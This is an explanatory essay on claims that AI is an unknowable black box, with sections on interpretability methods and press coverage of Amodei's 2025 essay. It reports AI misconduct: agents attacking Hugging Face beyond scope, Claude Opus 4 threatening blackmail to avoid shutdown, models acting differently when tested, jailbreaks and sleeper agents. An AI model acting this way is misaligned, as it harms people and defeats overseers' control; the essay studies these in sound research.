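# Claims that AI is an unknowable black box, and what they leave out about alignment research in policy debates

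## What does it mean to call an AI model a black box?

In engineering, a black box is a device that its users know only by its inputs and outputs. In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase can mean either that nobody, including the developers, can explain a model's inner workings, or that a company could describe much of how its system works but chooses not to. The difference matters in policy debates, where people cite the black box to argue that governments should ban the most advanced systems, that courts cannot fairly make developers pay for harm, or that technical standards for such systems make no sense.

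*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) points out that calling an AI model a black box is both a claim that we do not know how it works and a political complaint that this lack of knowledge blocks public scrutiny. The metaphor also groups together problems that have little in common, including the size of the calculations and the public's lack of technical literacy.

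Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Alignment researchers rely on interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, and on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Calling AI an unknowable black box implies a claim about how much interpretability and evaluations have revealed about AI systems.

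### How developers train a neural network, and what they know about the result

The general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by another number, called a weight, then adds the products and passes on the result with a small adjustment. The largest models have billions or trillions of weights. Programmers write the code for this arithmetic, but they do not choose the weights, which are set during training.

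In the first stage, pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text through the network. At each point in a text, the network outputs a probability for every word that could come next. A formula called the training objective, L = −log p, gives the error, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that did come next. The error is about 0.7 if p was 0.5, and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. The training program then works out, for every weight w, whether a slightly larger value would have raised or lowered the error, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it, replacing w with w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small step size. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised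 chips.

In the next stage, post-training, developers train the network further on examples of good answers, reward outputs that human raters prefer and penalise those they dislike. They alternate this with tests until the results meet their specifications. Then they add other software, such as filters that block harmful requests, and release the product.

By the time an AI model has been trained and tested, its developers know a good deal about it. They designed its architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its units, and wrote its training objective. They have the training data, although no one could read all of it, as well as their own test results and a record of the safety problems that came up along the way. They can also read every weight and trace every multiplication, so "box," which suggests something closed, is a slightly odd word for the model.

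Engineers lack an account of why a network's weights produce a particular output. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, gives the example of an engineer who looks up the value at some unit deep in the network, finds that it is 0.42, and learns nothing from it. The network spreads information over many units, so engineers struggle to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity is ignorance of why a finished network gives a particular output. Learning opacity is ignorance of how training arrived at that network, and it persists even for someone with full access to the learning mechanism.

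Developers also cannot work out how a model will behave from its training objective, even if they know the exact formula, because predicting the next word well overlaps only partly with giving accurate and helpful answers.

### Complexity, secrecy and the observer's lack of training

Calling an AI model a black box means that it is opaque to someone. The same system can be opaque to one person and clear to another, a point that *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) takes from the scholar Jenna Burrell. It is therefore useful to ask what would make a system clear to the people who find it opaque. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the legal scholar Cofone (2026) distinguishes three kinds of opacity, caused by technical complexity, deliberate secrecy or a literacy gap.

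An AI model can be called a black box because a company keeps information about it secret. A subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Journalists at STAT found that managers told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecasts. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool was introduced. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. (People who appeal probably have the strongest cases, so their success rate is weak evidence of the error rate among the rest.) The company resisted disclosure for years, until a federal court ordered it in March 2026 to hand over internal documents. These figures are directly relevant to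 whether the tool was harming people, and nobody needed to look inside the model to get them.

An AI system can also seem like a black box to people who lack the training to understand it, and this literacy gap closes when someone with that training explains the system. Swofford and Champod interviewed laboratory managers, lawyers, judges and others about algorithms for weighing forensic evidence, and one of their questions assumed that even the developers of machine-learning methods cannot understand them. Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022), who work on forensic data science, replied in *The opacity myth* that this is false for the methods used in their field. Judges may well find those methods baffling because they lack the relevant training. Sometimes the public instead lacks usable test results. *There is no free benchmark* (2026), on AI tools for lawyers, calls a shortage of such public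 results "illegibility" and distinguishes it from uninterpretable models and from developers' secrecy about how they build them.

Technical complexity is the only one of these that marks a limit of science. Neither a court order nor an expert witness removes it, because the developer, even with complete access, does not understand how the model works either. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, illustrate this. Releasing the weights ends the secrecy about them and lets outside researchers study the model directly, but those researchers face the same trillion uninterpreted numbers as the developer. Cofone grants that this limit is real, but also writes that opacity "isn't a fact about technology". That seems right for the insurer's forecasting tool but too strong for a large language model.

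Some writers think the limit is permanent. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on international AI governance, treats opacity as "structural and enduring". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition* holds that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice (too many weights for a person to check) and in principle. Demichelis calls the hope of complete explanation vain, and part of his reasoning is hard to fault. An explanation that left nothing out would be as large as the model, and so of little use. But this argument applies only to complete explanations. Demichelis himself expects partial interpretations and thinks researchers should aim for them.

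Scientists have also worked with opaque tools for a long time. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts how the philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of "epistemic opacity" for computer simulations. Researchers sometimes treat a model as a black box on purpose, to ignore details irrelevant to the job. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running many random trials, even though they were inscrutable in practice. But physicists know which quantity a simulation should estimate, while it is much less clear what would count as the right answer across everything people ask a chatbot.

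### Kroll's argument that no system is wholly inscrutable

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Kroll (2018) argues against describing AI systems as black boxes. People build or operate a system for some purpose, and somebody has to judge it adequate to that purpose before putting it into use. Other people can ask for the reasons behind that judgement and examine them, so there is always something to understand about a deployed system, however obscure its mechanism.

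Kroll describes two routes to that understanding, using terms from logic. Intensional understanding comes from the design: what the builders wanted, which alternatives they rejected, what requirements they set and how they checked them. Extensional understanding comes from measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes. His example of this is ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a risk score that informs bail decisions in the United States. Working from outside the system, the journalists found that the score wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll accepts that an audit can never be guaranteed to recover a system's full mechanism, but he thinks this matters less than people suppose, and that talk of unforeseeable effects "pre-apologizes for that system's failures".

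Kroll's argument is harder to apply to general-purpose models. One can ask whether a credit-scoring model does its job, but a chatbot answers questions about tax, poetry and chest pain without its developer ever having decided that it was fit for each. Kroll, writing four years before ChatGPT, did consider teams that apply learning technology to data without settling what the result is for. He called the resulting inscrutability a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness", and the use of inadequate technology malpractice. Taken literally, that would condemn building general-purpose models at all. Some people would welcome that conclusion, but a paper about single-purpose software cannot give it enough support.

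A looser version of Kroll's argument holds up better, because releasing a general-purpose model is itself a decision that developers make on evidence. They test models against their own specifications, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. That year several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is the kind of adequacy judgement Kroll has in mind, and the companies were unusually frank about what they did not know. When another firm builds a product on the model, such as a symptom checker, that firm does choose a use, so Kroll's argument applies to it almost in full.

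Two parts of Kroll's argument do not carry over to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Measurement from outside works best when the range of inputs is narrow, and people can type anything into a chatbot. Kroll also attributes inscrutability to power relations rather than technical complexity, and cites aviation, where very complex systems still carry robust safety guarantees. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, engineers in mature safety-critical industries can often meet quantifiable reliability thresholds, and computer scientists cannot yet do the same for AI. The makers of frontier models have as much power over their systems as anyone could, and they still cannot explain the outputs.

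### Unexplained, unpredictable, uncontrollable, unknowable

People who call AI a black box tend to switch between four claims. Each has a true version and a much stronger version that needs proof.

| Claim | Weak version, which is true | Strong version, which needs proof |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained | Nobody can give a complete account of why a large model produced a particular output. | Nobody can explain any part of a model's behaviour. |
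| Unpredictable | Developers cannot foresee every output, or every ability a new model will have. | Tests and past behaviour are no guide to what a model will do. |
| Uncontrollable | No known safeguard holds against every input, and no developer can guarantee one that will. | Nothing developers do shifts a model's behaviour dependably, and nothing ever could. |
| Unknowable | Some facts about a model are out of reach today, and some may stay so. | Nobody can know anything about what a model will do. |

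Calling an AI model a black box can mean that people cannot explain it, cannot predict it, or cannot control it, and none of these claims implies the next. Meteorologists can explain a thunderstorm and still fail to predict it a month ahead. Doctors have predicted the effects of drugs without knowing how the drugs worked. An operator who cannot predict a system's next output can often still block that output or switch the system off.

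*Brokerage in the Black Box* discusses opacity using the common example of an image classifier that labelled huskies as wolves because the photographs had snow in the background. Researchers identified the snow as the cause using LIME, a method that measures how much each part of an input contributes to an output. LIME is rough and has well-known limits, but it explained part of the classifier's behaviour. The example therefore contradicts the strong form of the claim that AI is a black box, in which "black box" means that a model's behaviour is entirely unexplained.

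The claim that AI is "unpredictable" is harder to assess. Chatbots generate text by sampling from probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. This is partly a design decision, since, as Kroll notes, engineers can make even systems that use randomness fully reproducible. New abilities are a deeper problem, because they sometimes appear during training in ways that developers did not foresee even with full information about the set-up. Test results also transfer imperfectly to real use. The most serious support for the strong version of the claim is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, and tests are misleading if a model behaves well only when tested. Yet some behaviour is quite regular. When researchers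 put questions related to suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all three reliably refused the high-risk "how-to" questions and answered the very low-risk factual ones, but they diverged on the questions in between. The study is therefore a good guide to how these models behave at the extremes and a poor one for the middle range.

The evidence that AI is "uncontrollable" is mixed for the weak version of the claim, and there is none for the first half of the strong version. Researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense or in a language that was rare in the training data. Others have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. So developers can influence how models behave, but imperfectly. The second half of the strong version, that nothing ever could keep an advanced AI under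 control, usually concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Tests on present models can neither refute nor establish that claim, so it needs a separate argument.

The strong form of "unknowable" is the easiest to reject, since a single dependable finding about a single model contradicts it.

### When a claim understates progress

A claim understates progress when it denies or omits a capability that tests have shown, whether the capability is a model's or researchers' ability to measure, explain or change what models do. "Nothing can be known about what it will do" understates progress, but "We cannot guarantee safety" does not, because no test has shown that anyone can guarantee it.

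*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) uses "underclaiming" for scholarly claims implying that the best AI systems are much less capable than they are. In one of its examples, Jia and Liang altered passages in a reading-comprehension test in 2017 in a way that fooled programs but not people. The best system they studied fell from a score of 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the same altered passages, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as a finding about "current deep learning systems". An accurate result can therefore mislead readers about what current systems can do if its date is left out.

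Another of Bowman's cases resembles the slide from a weak claim to a strong one. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, understood as a relation between words and the world. Bowman finds this convincing under some definitions of meaning. Other researchers then repeated the argument as though it showed that particular models must perform badly at particular tasks, but it does not show that.

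Every statement leaves something out, so a reasonable test of an omission is whether the missing information would affect the speaker's conclusion. "Nobody fully understands how these models work" is fine in a speech that asks for more research money, but in a speech arguing that inspection is pointless, it leaves out information the audience needs to judge the argument.

Bowman's practical concern is that researchers who worry about harm may be tempted to play down what systems can do, hoping to discourage their use. But an operator who sees every day that a system works has little reason to trust critics who deny it, and will then ignore them when they correctly say that the system is hurting people. Bowman is equally clear that hype is real and causes harm too.

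### A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a general-purpose chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. It tells him he can. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and he ends up in hospital.

Before release, the chatbot's maker could have known:

- that people would ask the chatbot about their medicines;
- that models of this kind state falsehoods at some rate, and what the rate was for this model on whatever questions about drug interactions the company chose to ask it;
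- whether its own tuning had made matters worse. In one study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, unsafe medical advice among them, while their benchmark scores (results on standard tests) stayed about the same. A company looking only at benchmarks would have missed this, and one that compared medical conversations before and after the tuning could have caught it;
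- which situations it had left untested, such as long conversations or less common languages.

Some knowledge of this sort exists, but it is patchy. A study of more than 300,000 interactions in a medical setting found that models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes the philosopher London, who argues that doctors' causal knowledge is often fragmentary, and that in such cases "careful empirical validation" of a treatment matters more than an explanation of how it works. Critics answer that systems which detect only correlations could erode patients' trust. Chatbots also raise the difficulty that Kroll's argument ran into, because a drug trial validates a treatment for a stated condition, while a general chatbot has no comparable stated use.

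After the event, the maker could find out more:

- what the man typed, which version of the model answered and whether any filter fired, provided that the company kept its logs;
- how often the error recurs when engineers put the same question a thousand times;
- which details bring it on, by changing the drug, the wording or the tone of the conversation one at a time;
- whether a correction works, by retraining the model or adding a filter and then running the same questions again.

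With present methods, the maker could not fully explain how the training data and weights led to that sentence, determine how many other questions that no one had asked yet would draw out an equally dangerous answer, or guarantee that its correction had dealt with all of them.

The company can truthfully say afterwards that it could not have known its chatbot would give this answer to this man. But the claim that nobody can know what these models will do contradicts the results of any drug-interaction tests it ran. If it ran none, it chose not to find out how the chatbot answers such questions.

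## Where does the claim that nobody understands AI come from, and who uses it?

AI researchers have complained for decades that they do not understand their own systems. In 1974 John McCarthy, who had organised the conference that launched the field, called opacity the "disease" of AI systems, according to *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a harsher criticism from outside the field. In his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that a few early successes let AI researchers put off their conceptual problems, as alchemists had done.

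The complaints grew with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) collects several of them. Pedro Domingos wrote in 2012 that successful machine learning takes a good deal of "black art" that textbooks do not teach. Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, compared the field to alchemy, and François Chollet, also at Google, described how engineers adjust their algorithms as "folklore and magic spells". Stuart Russell called deep learning "a kind of magic" and said that nobody knew why it worked.

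Russell was asking why deep learning works so well in general, whereas policymakers usually want to know why a particular model gave a particular answer. Rahimi and Chollet were also criticising their colleagues' habits, so they were probably not expressing awe.

In policy debates, campaigners first used "black box" to complain about secrecy. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) recalls that AI ethics advocates wanted to know what data and rules banks used to automate loan decisions. The banks' models were fairly small, and the advocates were not asking about the mathematics inside them.

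### What Amodei wrote in April 2025

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He thought they were right to be alarmed, and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

Amodei explained that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chose those words, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Developers set the conditions for training, much as a gardener chooses the species and puts up a trellis, and the details emerge on their own. In a footnote he compared AI models to economies and snowflakes, which people understand in principle but not in detail. This is the weak version of "unexplained". He also made the stronger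 claim that because developers don't understand the mechanisms, they can't "meaningfully predict" whether a model will deceive people or seek power.

Much of the essay is about progress. Amodei wrote that for decades most people thought nobody could ever open the black box, and then described what researchers had found by trying:

- Anthropic's researchers had identified more than 30 million "features" in one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Features are patterns of internal activity that match concepts people recognise.
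- They could strengthen a feature and watch the behaviour change. When they did this with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.
- They had traced some chains of steps, such as how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas.
- In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

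Amodei acknowledged that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million found so far were a small fraction. Researchers had also found only a few of the chains of concepts, working by hand. Anthropic still aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei would bet strongly on something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

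It is doubtful that Anthropic will meet the target. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on stress-testing alignment, wrote that auditing models for misalignment was "starting to get really hard" and that researchers would need new techniques to keep up. He named interpretability as one possible source. He does not sound as if he expects to detect most problems reliably within months, though this is only one remark.

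Overall, Amodei argues in the essay for quickly spending more on interpretability. He describes people's understanding of AI as incomplete, and says researchers can improve it.

### What was left when others quoted him

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column on an American news site, brought Amodei's warning to a general audience on 9 June. The columnists quoted his two sentences about ignorance and left out the features, the planted flaw and the 2027 target. They printed a statement from Anthropic that its researchers had made "significant strides" and pointed readers to one of the company's papers, but they did not describe the progress.

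The columnists' claims also became stronger as the column went on. They first wrote that the companies "don't know exactly why or how" their models work, which is accurate. By the end, they wrote that models invent facts and threaten people, "and no one knows why". But developers know at least part of why models invent facts, since pre-training rewards likely text whether or not it is true. Axios editor Scott Rosenberg was more careful in 2023, when he wrote that developers cannot *always* explain or predict what their systems do.

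A week later, in another *Behind the Curtain* column (2025), Axios' columnists called the workings of large language models "a mystery to the AI companies". They immediately conceded that the companies know the training data and the general patterns that models use to answer. This time they used the claim as the first step in a scenario that ends with AI wiping out humanity.

Other writers included more of the research. Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism*, from January 2026, repeats that experts do not know exactly what happens inside models but also covers Anthropic's tools for tracing a model's work on a task. It quotes Bowen Baker of OpenAI, who said that monitoring models' written reasoning had been "pretty wildly successful" at catching them doing bad things.

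In February 2026 the New Yorker published a profile of Anthropic by Gideon Lewis-Kraus under the headline "What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either". In it, Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its interpretability research, called it "crazy" to use these models in high-stakes situations without understanding them. Olah's remark is about when people should use a model, and someone can agree with it while thinking that researchers already understand a fair amount.

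Olah spoke again in May 2026 at the Vatican, where Pope Leo XIV was presenting *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) about AI. Anthropic's website has the full text, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026). Olah said that his team keeps "finding things that are mysterious, even unsettling", including internal states that function like joy and fear, and that he did not know what this meant. His uncertainty was about how to interpret what his team had found by looking inside models.

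The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported the speech in *What Happens Inside AI's Mind Is "Mysterious, Unsettling"*, and added that Amodei had warned in a 2025 essay that "We do not understand how our own AI creations work." The article included nothing else from the essay. It placed the quotation in a discussion of whether AI models might be conscious, a question Amodei had mentioned only in passing and set aside.

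Pope Leo XIV was more careful than some of the journalists. According to PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war*, he wrote that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them, and that the systems' internal representations and processes remain unknown "at present", which leaves room for progress.

On 4 September 2026, the day after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) returned to the subject, this time describing the interpretability teams at several companies and the tools Google DeepMind had released for looking inside models. The columnists also wrote that the developers admit they "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it". With the qualifier "fully", both halves of that are true, but "because" is questionable, since explaining a model and controlling it are separate problems.

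The column's own example complicates the link. In July 2026 OpenAI gave a group of AI agents a benchmark to solve, and they attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Investigators could read one agent's written reasoning, in which it noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway. Written reasoning may not match what a model is computing, and there was so much evidence that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. Still, they partly explained a serious loss of control.

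These few articles are not a representative sample of the press, but they show how easily a reader can come across Amodei's admission without the reasons he gave for hope.

### The same claim in opposite camps

People who want to ban the most advanced AI use the claim that nobody understands it. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in its book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the supporters of a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Others say it is unfair to make developers pay for harm they could not foresee, an excuse Senator Josh Hawley accuses AI companies of making. A third group says it is too early for technical standards, as Representative Zoe Lofgren did in a letter opposing a California AI safety bill.

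Amodei is partly in this last group. He wrote that governments should not yet require companies to scan their models, since "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". But he wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, and he supported export controls on chips to China, partly to give interpretability research more time. Axios' columnists cited the same lack of understanding to criticise a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the Pope wrote that opacity makes it harder to assign responsibility, and called for clear responsibility at every stage, from design to use.

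The claim that nobody understands AI does not by itself justify banning AI, opposing liability or opposing standards. Supporters of a ban also have to assume that people should not build what they cannot explain. Opponents of liability have to assume that a developer who cannot explain a model also could not have foreseen the harm it did. Opponents of standards have to assume that nobody can test a system without understanding how it works inside. All three assumptions are open to argument, and people often leave them unstated.

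### Critics who think the mystery is useful to companies

Campolo and Crawford argue that talk of mystery protects the people who build AI. They use the term "enchanted determinism" for descriptions of deep learning as magical and beyond present science, and as accurate enough to reveal people's identities, emotions and character. The accuracy makes an explanation seem unnecessary, and the lack of one makes the accuracy seem superhuman.

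Campolo and Crawford's best example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University, who used a neural network to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. Its reported accuracy was 81% for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski struggled to explain the result. They suggested that faces hold more information about orientation than the human brain can perceive, and they pointed to a disputed theory about prenatal hormones. Campolo and Crawford note that the study included only white people and only two genders, and that it took each person's orientation from their own dating profile. These facts bear directly on how far to trust the result, and anyone could learn them without examining the network's internals.

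Campolo and Crawford are less convincing on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A reporter called one of its moves beautiful, and Lee said he was speechless. Campolo and Crawford reply that the program was only analysing patterns across every possible move. No program could examine every possible move in Go, and Lee had good reason to be surprised, because even a correct account of the method would not explain why AlphaGo chose that move.

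They also argue that this way of talking puts AI systems beyond liability, and they sum up the attitude as "how could we have known?" That phrase is their shorthand, not a quotation from a company. Their sources are published papers, interviews and press reports. Several of the researchers they quote were complaining that colleagues did not understand their methods, so those researchers were probably not trying to shield anyone from blame.

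Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accuses AI companies of "algorithmic agnotology", a term based on the historian Robert Proctor's word for the strategic production of ignorance. In her abstract for Harvard's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), she writes that companies blur epistemic uncertainty, which more research could settle, with stochastic uncertainty, which nobody could ever settle, and so pass off secrecy as an inevitable result of the technology. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the talk, on Tech Policy Lab's *Distinguished Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, companies present AI's limitations as "mysterious rather than systemic".

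Chatbots choose words partly at random, so nobody can predict their exact wording, but a developer can measure their error rate on questions about drug interactions. A company that answers questions about the error rate by talking about the randomness is doing what Nelson describes.

Amodei's essay is a poor example of the strategic blurring that Nelson describes, though, because he treats the ignorance as something that research can cure, with a plan and a date. Journalists who had no AI product to protect left this out when they quoted him, so the blurring can evidently happen without a strategy behind it.

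*Tech Policy Lab's Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI's agnotology* (Society + Technology at UW, 2025) reports that Nelson compared AI companies with tobacco and fossil-fuel companies in her 2025 lecture. That comparison needs strong evidence. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, which showed that they had known about the dangers of smoking while disputing them in public. Nelson lists her evidence as company statements, media coverage and scholarly literature. These sources can show that companies talk about uncertainty in a confusing way, but not that they privately know better.

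Salvaggio quotes Amodei's sentences about how little is understood and accepts them as an accurate description of the problem interpretability researchers are trying to solve. He objects that people use this real mystery to cover things that are not mysterious. Companies choose their training data, the criteria they use to judge it, and the system prompt, which is the hidden text that instructs a chatbot before the user types anything. They could publish all of these today. His example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk promised would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. Salvaggio says its distinctive character came from a line in the system prompt telling it to give "truthful and based insights".

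Salvaggio also reinterprets a test that Axios had covered. Anthropic had its Claude Opus 4 model act as an assistant at a fictional company, where emails revealed that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened blackmail in 84% of runs. Axios' columnists wrote that Anthropic did not know why. He replies that the testers had left the model two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown, so the result was unsurprising.

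Salvaggio says that the model simply produced text to suit the scenario. He is right that the scenario explains a great deal, and Anthropic published the details he relies on. But accepting the shutdown would have fitted the prompt too, so the prompt does not explain why the model chose blackmail so much more often. His explanation would have fitted any result, so we learn little from it about what the model would do in a different scenario.

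Campolo and Crawford, Nelson, and Salvaggio all rely on public material. None of it shows that a company knew something about its models that it claimed not to know, so these critics infer motive from who benefits. Documents that show this may exist, and a court order like the one against the American insurer over its care forecasts could bring them to light. Without them, the charge of deliberate deception is a reasonable but unproven suspicion.

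The claim can also be criticized regardless of the speaker's motive. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that people often overstate technical opacity, because a company can disclose substantial information about even the most opaque algorithm. A company can also benefit from ignorance without lying, by not investigating. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes technology companies as wary of investigating the effects of their own products, in case the findings strengthen the case for regulation.

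### Are developers who admit ignorance being candid?

The developers can answer that admitting ignorance can hurt their business. Amodei writes that opacity keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses, and that it can be a legal barrier in mortgage lending, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions. Olah told his audience at the Vatican that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and he asked for outside critics. People deserve some extra trust when they say things that hurt their own interests. The narrow claim is also true no matter who makes it, as Salvaggio accepts.

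But Anthropic has something to gain as well. In the same essay, Amodei says the company will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that will pay for explanations. He recommends light regulation at home and export controls that would hold back Chinese competitors. His warning that AI may soon match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" is also an advertisement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (10 September 2026) says AI companies have to talk about both the modest tools that most people use and the far more powerful systems that their own staff see, and that almost every version of what they say "sounds suspicious".

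I think Amodei and Olah are probably sincere, but a company can be candid about what nobody knows without disclosing what it has measured or could measure. Legislators would learn more about this by asking for test results than by guessing at motives.

### Does this language change anyone's mind?

Campolo and Crawford write that enchanted language "shields" AI's creators from accountability, and Nelson writes that manufactured ignorance has consequences for democratic governance. Both are claims about cause and effect, but neither comes with a measurement. Journalists in the United States and India repeated Amodei's sentence, which shows that they found it striking but not that it changed the views of any reader, judge or legislator.

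Researchers could test the effect on the public by randomly assigning people to three groups. One group would see Amodei's sentence alone, the second would see it with the progress he described and the 2027 target, and the third would see neither. All three would then answer questions about bans, liability and standards. If the first two groups gave different answers, the missing context would matter.

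Legislators would be harder to study. Researchers could search speeches and hearing transcripts for the claim and check whether legislators who repeat it vote differently from those who do not. But a difference in votes would not show that the claim had persuaded anyone, because a legislator who already wants a ban or opposes liability will probably look for a quotation that supports that position.

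## What can researchers already find out by looking inside a model?

Researchers who have a model's weights can record every one of its activations, the numbers that its units pass on while it processes a text. Interpretability researchers have tested whether activations reveal anything about a model's behaviour and whether the effects of changing them can be predicted. If AI models were wholly inscrutable, the answer to both questions would be no. Since 2025, these researchers have also tested their own methods by planting faults in models and counting how often auditors find them.

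### Reading activations with probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest method is a linear probe, a small classifier that engineers train on a larger model's activations. The maker of the chatbot that told a man on warfarin he could add ibuprofen might want to know whether the network distinguishes dangerous drug combinations from harmless ones. Engineers could write a thousand questions about each kind, run them through the network and save the activations at one layer, which gives a list of numbers, h, for each question. Without changing the chatbot's weights, they would then fit the formula p = σ(w·h + b), where w is a list of the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability, p, that the question concerns a dangerous combination. If the probe correctly sorts questions it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the distinction.

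That does not prove that the chatbot uses the distinction when it answers, because a probe can pick up information that the rest of the network doesn't use. A probe also detects only what engineers thought to look for and could supply examples of. Probes can still be useful against a known danger. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes detected when "sleeper agents", models with a planted hidden trigger, were defecting.

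When researchers do not know in advance what to look for, they can use a sparse autoencoder. A single unit often responds to several things that seem unrelated, so reading units one by one is confusing. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to describe each set of activations as a mixture of a few items from a long list of "features". It computes the strength of each feature, f = max(0, Eh + c), and then tries to rebuild the original activations from those strengths, ĥ = Df + d. Training sets E, D, c and d so as to minimise

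L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises descriptions that use many features, and λ sets how heavily. Suppose λ is 0.01 and every active feature has strength 1. A description with 40 active features and an error of 0.2 scores 0.6, while one with 5 active features and an error of 0.5 scores 0.55, so training favours the shorter one. The shorter description is easier to read but leaves out more of what the network computed. Researchers then name each feature by making an informed guess from the texts that activate it most strongly. They used this method to find the features that Amodei described in his 2025 essay, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

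In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the units in neural networks were less confusing than his field had thought. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, one of his examples was a unit in an image-recognition network that responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as a sign that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata found that the unit also responded to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann or a snail's shell, and concluded that it detects pointed shapes. He then returned to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 units. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of them. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

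A sample of 500 gives the true share to within about four percentage points, so the doubt is about what counts as "one main meaning". Cammarata also gives a preliminary figure of roughly 90% for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work a solid contribution but warns that the figures behind the rise from 1.7% to 90% are not directly comparable. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

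### Changing activations and tracing a computation

Researchers can also change a model's activations while it runs, which is called steering. They collect pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same question, and subtract the average activations for one group from those for the other. They then add this difference, scaled to the strength they want, to the activations as the model writes. If the output becomes more honest, the added difference has a causal effect on honesty, which a probe alone cannot establish.

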